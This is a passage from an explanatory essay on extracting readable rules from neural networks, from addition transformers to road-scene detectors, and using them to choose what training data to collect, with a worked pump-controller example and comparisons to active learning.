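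Quirke and Barez found that their network did well on sums like 45 + 55 and badly on sums like 445 + 555. They say their analysis predicted this failure and an experiment confirmed it, although their training curves had also pointed to these sums. They had not confirmed by experiment how the network's final step combines the three pieces of information. Still, the network's overall accuracy, which they put at 99% in later work, fits the calculation.

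That later work is *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024). The researchers looked for the cases their early models got wrong and changed 60% of the training data to include more of them. For addition, they altered digits so that more columns added up to 9. For subtraction, they added more questions with negative answers, and more with two identical numbers, because an early model had answered these with −000000. With six-digit numbers, the share of identical pairs rose from 0.0001% to 0.6%.

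Of the 46 models trained, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions. A million random ten-digit additions would include about 300 from the class with the longest chains of carries, so these 29 models can't be failing on most of them.

Extra data alone did not achieve this. The first network's training data already contained more long carries than chance would produce. Quirke and colleagues report that adding even more hard examples made a one-layer model train faster but did not reduce its final loss. Adding attention heads did not reduce it either. The smallest design that significantly reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each. The extracted algorithm has no step that could take a carry past a second 9, which helps explain why the one-layer model's final loss did not fall. An engineer who only counted the training examples with long carries might have kept adding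 data that the network could not use.

The accurate models use a different algorithm. They label each column as producing a carry, not producing one, or, when its digits add up to 9, uncertain. They then use the columns to the right to resolve each uncertain column. To check this account, the researchers disabled all but 48 of the 152 components in a five-digit model, keeping the ones they had identified as important. The model kept 94% of its original accuracy, but it kept none when they left 48 random components active instead.

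### Programs from small transformers

Working out an algorithm by hand takes a lot of effort. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automates much of the work. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The method first translates the network into an equivalent program, assuming that a linear formula can replace one of the network's standard steps. It then deletes every part that barely affects the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations.

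The deletions can remove almost all of the translated program. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full translation has 16,201,616 lines, and the final program has three. It counts each character and outputs the one with the highest count.

The researchers trained networks on sequences of up to about 50 symbols and tested whether they still worked on sequences of 51 to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave exactly the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs:

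| Type of task | Networks that worked on longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 of 8 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |

In these experiments, a successful extraction was a reliable sign that the network generalised to longer sequences. A failed extraction was harder to interpret, because 5 of the 11 failures involved networks that generalised well. The 90% threshold also allows a program to differ from its network on up to one input in ten, enough to hide an error like the one with long carries.

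The method is hard to use for predicting failures, mainly because it produced no program for any network that failed to generalise. An engineer could take the lack of a program as a sign that the network may have a problem, but she couldn't tell from it which inputs will go wrong. Weiss and colleagues' method also failed to describe the email network, but it returned specific strings for her to check.

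### How far extraction reaches in large language models

The networks in the addition and decompilation experiments are tiny, and each does one job or a few related ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined arithmetic in four general language models with 6 to 70 billion weights, including Llama 3. They looked for the individual units, or neurons, that matter when a model completes a prompt such as "226 − 68 =".

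In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of its correct answers to arithmetic prompts. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them together raise the score of the correct number. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern they had defined. When they disabled the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the prompts that fitted it fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other prompts.

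These heuristics are rules in the ordinary sense, but they explain how the model does arithmetic much better than they predict where it fails. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. They first checked whether too few heuristics covered the prompts with wrong answers, which would be the equivalent of a gap, but those prompts had more relevant neurons on average. The neurons did give the correct number slightly less total support on those prompts, but calculating that support requires running the model on the prompt and knowing the answer.

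Other evidence on arithmetic in language models is mixed. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that small transformers add the digits in one layer and handle the carries in the next, and reported suggestive signs of the same procedure in three language models with 7 billion weights each. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their algorithms apply to frontier models. They cite a 2025 analysis that found Claude 3.5 Haiku combines memorised sums with estimates of the answer's size.

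Sometimes a model's errors are regular enough to predict without looking inside it. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studies errors at certain carry positions in long additions, which it calls close carries. For some models, the errors are consistent with each close carry going wrong independently with the same probability p, so a sum with n close carries fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, a sum with 15 close carries would fail about 14% of the time. This formula identifies risky inputs in advance, but it doesn't explain what the model does at those positions.

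For ordinary text, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They worked on one attention head at a time and broke its output down into features, which are recurring patterns of activity. They then looked for three types of rule that determine when a feature becomes active:

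- A skip-gram rule requires one word to appear somewhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule describes an exception. If the city is Montreal, the same pattern suppresses "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often a word appears.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in the higher layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the inputs that activated a feature most strongly from inputs that didn't activate it at all.

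The absence rules are the most relevant to finding gaps. One feature appears to respond to the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text weakens it. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and such exceptions don't show up in those texts. In the first layer, Friedman and colleagues confirmed these exceptions by adding the suppressing word to real examples, and each added copy of the word weakened the feature further. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that fitted a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing word, so a description that ignored it would still be right most of the time.

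These rules are still far from predicting what the whole model will do, because each describes one feature of one head, and a model's answer depends on many heads and layers. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could express an entire language model, because its training data are so varied. They think it more likely that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. For example, both their copying network and real language models contain a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeats whatever followed it.

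Tests that use only a model's outputs can be applied to much larger models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about how three people are seated in three chairs. GPT-4, since overtaken by much stronger models, solved every puzzle that had a single answer. The researchers then gave it different sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, and checked whether it allowed the same further statements after each set. Its score on this compression test was only 21%. The test requires someone to write down the task's true rules, which is easy for these puzzles but impossible for most of what people ask language models to do.

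## Choosing what additional training data to collect

Once an engineer knows or suspects where a network fails, she can collect data there, as Quirke and colleagues did when they added sums with long carries. The work forms a loop:

1. Rank the regions by how often inputs will fall in them, how likely the network is to be wrong there, and how much a wrong answer costs.
2. Obtain inputs that satisfy the conditions of the top-ranked region.
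3. Find the correct answers without using the network.
4. Retrain the network on the old and new examples together.
5. Extract the rules again.
6. Test the new network on fresh examples, both from the region and from everywhere else.

### The loop on the pump

Suppose that calling an unsafe setting safe has a penalty of 100, while calling a safe setting unsafe has a penalty of 1, because it only stops the pump unnecessarily. For each region, the engineer multiplies the controller's forecast by the error rate and the penalty. She takes the error rates from the cross-validation of the log and assumes that its 18 ordinary errors divide evenly between the two sides of P = 6.

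| Region | Forecast per 1,000 inputs | Error rate | Cost of each error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T above 60, P above 3 and at most 6 (the hot corner) | 100 | 100% | 100 | 10,000 |
| T at most 60, P above 6 | 150 | 5% | 100 | 750 |
| T above 60, P above 6 | 20 | unknown | 1 | at most 20 |
| T at most 60, P above 3 and at most 6 | 300 | 4% | 1 | about 12 |

The hot corner ranks first by a wide margin, although its error rate comes from only two examples. The region with no examples ranks near the bottom. The extracted rule shows that the network outputs "unsafe" everywhere in it, so the only possible mistake there is a false alarm. The second pump network, whose boundary rises with temperature, outputs "safe" in most of that region, so the same gap could cost up to 2,000. We can distinguish these two cases by reading the rules but not by counting examples.

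Next, she needs inputs from the hot corner. Under the old operators, 0.2% of settings fall there, so getting 100 examples by random sampling would take about 50,000 draws, or five weeks at one a minute. On a test rig, she can set the temperature and pressure herself and needs only 100 runs. If the plant keeps unlabelled records, she could also search them for hot-corner settings and pay for only 100 labels.

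The conditions she added, "T is above 60" and "P is above 3", save her this work. The extracted rule alone wouldn't, because 100 random settings with P at most 6 would probably include none from the hot corner.

She has to measure whether each new setting is safe, because the network would label all 100 "safe" and retraining on those labels would reinforce its mistake.

The new data will help only if the network can represent the true boundary. That boundary has a step at T = 60, but a network with one hidden unit can represent only a straight line, so she may need more hidden units as well as more data. The one-layer addition model had a similar problem.

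After retraining, she extracts the rules again. If the loop has worked, they will include something like "if T is above 60 and P is above 3, unsafe". If the rule has "T is above 50" instead, the network now gives false alarms between 50 and 60, and she knows to measure in that range next.

Finally, she tests the network on another 100 settings from the hot corner. If it makes no errors, its error rate there could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The controller spends a tenth of its time in the corner, so errors there would add at most 0.3 percentage points to its overall error rate. She also has to test the other regions, since retraining may have moved the boundary there.

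### Generating faces that a network misreads

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, tested most of this loop on networks for monitoring drivers. Two of the networks classify which way a head is turned, and a third locates 27 points on a face. The method, SEDE, starts with real photographs that a network gets wrong, and produces rules about the settings of a simulator that draws faces:

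1. For each failure, it calculates how much the network's internal units contributed to the output, and groups photographs with similar patterns into clusters.
2. It searches the simulator's settings for varied images that belong to a cluster.
3. It searches for images in the cluster that the network gets wrong, and for similar images that it gets right.
4. A rule learner finds settings that separate the wrong images from the right ones, such as a head turned sideways by more than 50 degrees.
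5. The simulator generates new images that satisfy the rule. It also supplies the labels, since it knows the angle of every head it draws.

These rules describe the network's errors. SEDE groups the failures using the network's internal values, but the rules don't state what the network outputs.

To check the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 images from the rule for each of 26 clusters. The three networks were 87.0%, 85.2% and 43.2% accurate on random simulated images. Accuracy was lower on the images from every rule, significantly so for 25 of the 26, and was only 2% for one.

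They then retrained each network with 50 new images per cluster, together with all the real training photographs and 5% of the original simulated images. One control used the same number of random simulated images. The other chose, from a pool of random images, those closest to the centre of each cluster. The table shows accuracy on real photographs, in percent:

| Network | Before | Random images | Images closest to clusters | Images from rules |
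|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial points | 80.1 | 77.4 | 79.9 | 86.1 |
| Head direction, simpler simulator | 51.7 | 44.3 | 45.8 | 56.2 |
| Head direction, more detailed simulator | 51.0 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 69.7 |

With equal amounts of new data, accuracy was 9 to 14 percentage points higher when the rules guided collection than when images were collected at random. Part of this large difference may be due to the experiment's design. SEDE derives its rules from failures in the test set, and the table reports accuracy on test photographs, so the rule-guided images, unlike the random ones, were chosen to target some of the cases used for scoring. For each result, the researchers also retrained three times and kept the network with the best test accuracy, which raises the figures in all three retrained columns. The head-direction photographs came from only two people, one for training and one for testing,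 so some of the gain may be specific to one face.

The table also shows that unrealistic data can make a network worse. Random images from the simpler simulator did this to both of its networks, one by more than 7 points. Fahmy and colleagues think these images rarely contained the conditions that cause failures, so retraining gave too much weight to easy cases. They also warn that too many simulated images can teach a network features that real photographs lack, such as unusually regular faces. A simulator also limits which failures the rules can describe. SEDE found no failing images for one cluster, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator can't draw.

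### Describing road scenes

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) learned rules about whole scenes for object detectors in cars. They described random scenes in the programming language Scenic and rendered them with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One program places a car on a traffic island, 5 to 20 metres away and at a random angle. For each image, the researchers recorded whether the detector did well, along with features such as the weather, the time and the car's colour. They used decision trees and the anchors algorithm to find feature values associated with failure, added the resulting rule to the program, and generated 500 more images.

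The detector failed on 34.7% of the original traffic-island images. It failed on 87.2% when the car was a particular model, within 8.84 metres and in one part of the scene. Under the rules for the other three scenarios, the failure rate rose from 27.7% to 44.9%, from 38.3% to 83.4% and from 10.4% to 57.3%. These are the best results from four ways of learning the rules.

Such rules reduce the number of images needed to collect failures. In the last scenario, getting 100 failures would take about 960 images from the original program but only about 175 from the refined one. However, the rule used to refine the program has six conditions, including narrow colour ranges for two of the cars. The failure rules also had very low recall on the test images, and some covered none of the failures in that set. New data from such a rule could therefore fail to address most of the detector's failures.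 Kim and colleagues suggest using the images for retraining but report no retraining experiment.

These rules also describe the detector's errors. The researchers also tried using the detector's internal activity, recording which units were active when it succeeded or failed. This helped them find rules for success but tended to produce worse rules for failure. In the last scenario, one of these failure rules gave a failure rate of 9.9%, slightly below the original program's.

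Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, retrained a car detector using handwritten scenarios, which describe the data and were not derived from a network. They expected errors when one car partly hides another, so they replaced 250 of the 5,000 training images with scenes of overlapping cars. Averaged over eight runs, precision (the share of the detector's boxes that were correct) rose from 62.8% to 68.9% on overlapping cars and stayed at about 73% on ordinary scenes. Recall (the share of cars found) rose by less than the variation between runs.

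A second experiment began with a single failure, an image of one car that the detector reported as three. The researchers generated variants of the scene, changing some features and keeping others fixed. Precision on the original image was 33%. It averaged 80.3% when the car's model and colour varied, but only 50.5% when just the background did, so the background was a less likely cause. Further variants suggested that closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also mattered. The researchers then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and tested the detector on general scenes:

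| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The first row is a control for random collection, because the 400 images it keeps are random scenes with one car. The broader rule, "close to the camera", helped more than the rule that matched the original failure more exactly. *Scenic* suggests that the detector may have overfitted to the narrow range of angles. An engineer should therefore be wary of adding conditions to a rule just because they fit the failures she has already seen.

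*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to keep an aircraft on a runway's centreline. The researchers searched for conditions that made the aircraft stray from the line, ran specialised tests to confirm the causes, and used the results to retrain the network. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure and improved the system's overall performance.

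### Adding only the mistakes

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) extended a detector's training set using only images it got wrong. They generated images by pasting cars onto road backgrounds, so they knew the correct answers. They first trained the detector on 1,500 generated images, and its precision and recall on 750 ordinary test images were both above 98%. They then searched for images it got wrong, added 750 of them to the training set, and kept others for testing.

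On a test set made up entirely of such mistakes, the original detector's precision was 64.1%. Standard augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training images, raised it to 69.9%, and adding mistakes found by random search raised it to 77.0%. Standard augmentation is the fairer baseline, because the researchers chose the test images for the original detector's mistakes and almost any retrained detector would probably do better. Neither comparison shows whether collecting mistakes is better than collecting random images, because no control added new images regardless of whether the detector got them right.

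The researchers also recorded the features of each mistake in an "error table" and looked for patterns. In one set of 500 mistakes, 13 involved a forest road with one white car facing away and the other cars facing the camera. The table includes only errors, so it doesn't show how often the detector handled the same combination correctly.

Even so, the table made the search more efficient. In 10,000 attempts, a search guided by the table found 329 mistakes, compared with 103 for random search. But a search that spread its attempts evenly across the generator's settings found 287, so most of the improvement was possible without any information about the errors. The table's benefit was clearer in retraining, where 250 images found with its help gave a precision of 76.6%, about the same as 750 images found by random search.

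### Rewriting questions and targeting weak skills

A rule can describe a change to a text input. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for replacements that keep a sentence's meaning but turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. They generated paraphrases by translating sentences into other languages and back, then generalised the changes that caused errors into rules.

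One rule exposed a gap in the training data of a model that answers questions about images. Replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun, as in "Which color is the jet?", made 3.9% of its correct answers wrong. The model had learned from questions beginning with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" and "How", but none beginning with "Which". Changing "color" to "colour" made another 2.2% wrong, probably because the data came mostly from Americans.

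To fix these errors, the researchers applied the rules to the training sentences and kept the original labels, so the new examples took almost no extra work. They tested the effect by applying the same rules to validation sentences that the models had answered correctly. Training on the new examples reduced the error rate on these rewritten sentences from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about images, and from 12.6% to 3.4% for a model that judges film reviews. Errors on the ordinary validation data rose from 44.4% to 45.7% for image questions and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% for reviews, but neither change was statistically significant.

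The models learned to cope with these replacements, but the test used the same rules as the training, so it doesn't show whether they also got better at other phrasings. There was also no control that added other paraphrases. The rewritten examples can keep their original labels only if the rule preserves meaning. In a user study, experts accepted on average fewer than 9 of the 20 rules proposed for image questions, so people have to check the rules before using them.

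*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a language model's weaknesses by organising a benchmark's questions into a tree of skills. A language model describes the skill each question tests, and an algorithm groups similar descriptions into clusters, then divides these into smaller ones. For each branch, a statistical test checks whether the tested model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. A branch counts as a weakness only if every sufficiently large sub-branch also falls below the threshold. This prevents the method from reporting "algebra" when the real problem is abstract algebra.

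Scores can differ greatly between branches. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that requires trigonometry.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the weak branches are a good guide to what data to add. They used a language model to write new questions and answers, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, another model from 2024, on them. A control used the same number of questions, guided only by a general description of the benchmark. On mathematics, questions aimed at the weak branches improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as the control questions did, and they also did better than questions guided by two other methods of finding weaknesses. The comparison is well matched, but it covers only skills that the benchmark already tests. The answers came from a different model than the one being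 trained, as the loop requires, but that model may have made mistakes.

Sometimes a model appears weak because the labels are flawed. Zeng and colleagues also applied their method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. On one branch about sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked well below some much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Collecting more of these votes and training GPT-4 on them would have taught it to comply with toxic requests.

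### Comparison with active learning

Active learning also chooses which examples to label, but usually without rules. In its most common form, uncertainty sampling, the network processes a pool of unlabelled inputs, and its builders label those with the least certain predictions. For a network with two classes, these are the inputs with a predicted probability closest to 50%. Choosing inputs this way requires no readable features or knowledge of the subject, so it is easier to automate than reading rules.

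Uncertainty sampling works poorly where a network is confidently wrong. At T = 80 and P = 9, the second pump network wrongly assigns a probability of 99.9% to "safe", so the method would choose this setting almost last. It might still correct the mistake gradually, starting from settings where the network is undecided. At T = 62 and P = 7, for example, the network's score is exactly zero, and a measurement would show that the setting is unsafe. Retraining would lower the boundary at that temperature, and the next round could choose hotter settings. But this requires a pool of candidate settings that includes hot ones near the boundary, and the old operators' records have almost none.

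Another form of active learning is to train several networks and label the inputs on which they disagree. The two pump networks disagree at T = 80 and P = 9, so this method would select that setting immediately. In the hot corner, however, both networks wrongly output "safe", so the method would not select any settings there. An engineer who knows pumps could still find that mistake by reading the rules extracted from either network.

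None of the retraining experiments with faces, road scenes or text compared rules with uncertainty sampling, so they don't show which chooses better data. The two approaches can also be combined. SEDE favours images the network is unsure about when it searches for failures, then learns rules from the failures it finds.

A random sample from actual use doesn't depend on any theory of where the network fails, so it can reveal failures that no rule suggested. It also gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy. These advantages make it worth keeping part of the budget for random examples, even when a rule has identified an urgent gap.

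### Distorted frequencies and losses elsewhere

Adding 100 unsafe settings from the hot corner raises the share of unsafe examples in the pump log from 18.2% to 25.6%. This does little harm because temperature and pressure fully determine whether a setting is safe. The new share of hot-corner settings, about 9%, is also close to the controller's forecast of 10%.

The danger is greater when the same inputs can have different correct answers. For example, 90% of the settings in a region might be safe and 10% unsafe because of vibration, which nobody records. The log has 100 examples from this region, and the network outputs "safe" for all of them, which is the best it can do. If the engineer collects another 100 settings there at random, about 90 will be safe, so the proportions will stay about the same. But if she collects 100 of the network's mistakes instead, all of them will be unsafe.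 The region's training data will then be 55% unsafe, and the retrained network may output "unsafe" throughout the region and be wrong 90% of the time. Collecting by rule is safer in this respect than collecting only counterexamples, as long as the rule's conditions refer only to the inputs and she keeps every example that satisfies them.

Changing the mix of inputs doesn't always cause losses elsewhere. An appendix to *Scenic* (2018), the first version of the paper on the language, reports what happened when researchers replaced increasing shares of 1,000 ordinary two-car images with images of overlapping cars:

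| Share of overlapping-car images | Recall on ordinary scenes | Recall on overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% | 82.1% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 86.9% |
| 20% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Performance on ordinary scenes did not get worse, and most of the benefit came from the first 20%. An engineer can therefore collect data in batches and move on to another region when the improvement slows.

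Dreossi and colleagues found that a detector can get worse after retraining in ways that an ordinary test set would miss. They ran three rounds of retraining, each time adding mistakes made by the latest detector to the training data. After the second round, the best detector had a precision of 86.5% on test images from the first round of mistakes. The four detectors from the third round, trained with different amounts of new data, scored between 71.1% and 83.8% on those images. Precision on the original test set stayed above 98% throughout, so an engineer who relied on it wouldn't have noticed that the detector had become worse at problems she thought she had fixed. She needs to keep a separate test set for each region she repairs and run all of them after each round.

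Finding the mistakes also took longer each round, rising from about 6 hours in the first to 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The researchers stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat this as informal evidence that the detector had improved, but the evidence applies only to scenes their generator can produce.

### Regions where nobody can collect data

Some gaps have to remain. Cooper and colleagues could not ethically send pneumonia patients home at random, and running a hot pump at high pressure might destroy it. No driver should run a red light to produce training data either, but a simulator can create such events safely. *Scenic* reports 2,000 simulated right turns on each of two maps, with another car running a red light. The self-driving software, which had no neural network for perception, came too close to the other car in about 21% of the tests on one map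 and 17% on the other.

A simulator is useful in a gap only if it is accurate there. A pump simulator fitted to the operators' log will have learned as little about the hot corner as the network has, so its labels there will be no more reliable. The engineer needs a simulator that uses independent knowledge, such as laboratory measurements of how the seals behave when hot.

She could instead build her knowledge into the network by requiring that raising the temperature never makes the output safer. This would correct the second pump network at high pressure, where hot settings would have to be classified as unsafe, as the cool ones are. It would not correct the hot corner, because a network that ignores temperature already meets the requirement.

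If she can neither collect data nor supply the missing knowledge, she can stop the controller from using the network in that region. Explicit conditions make this easy to program. For example, when T is above 60 and P is above 3, the controller can lower the pressure without consulting the network, much as the old operators did.
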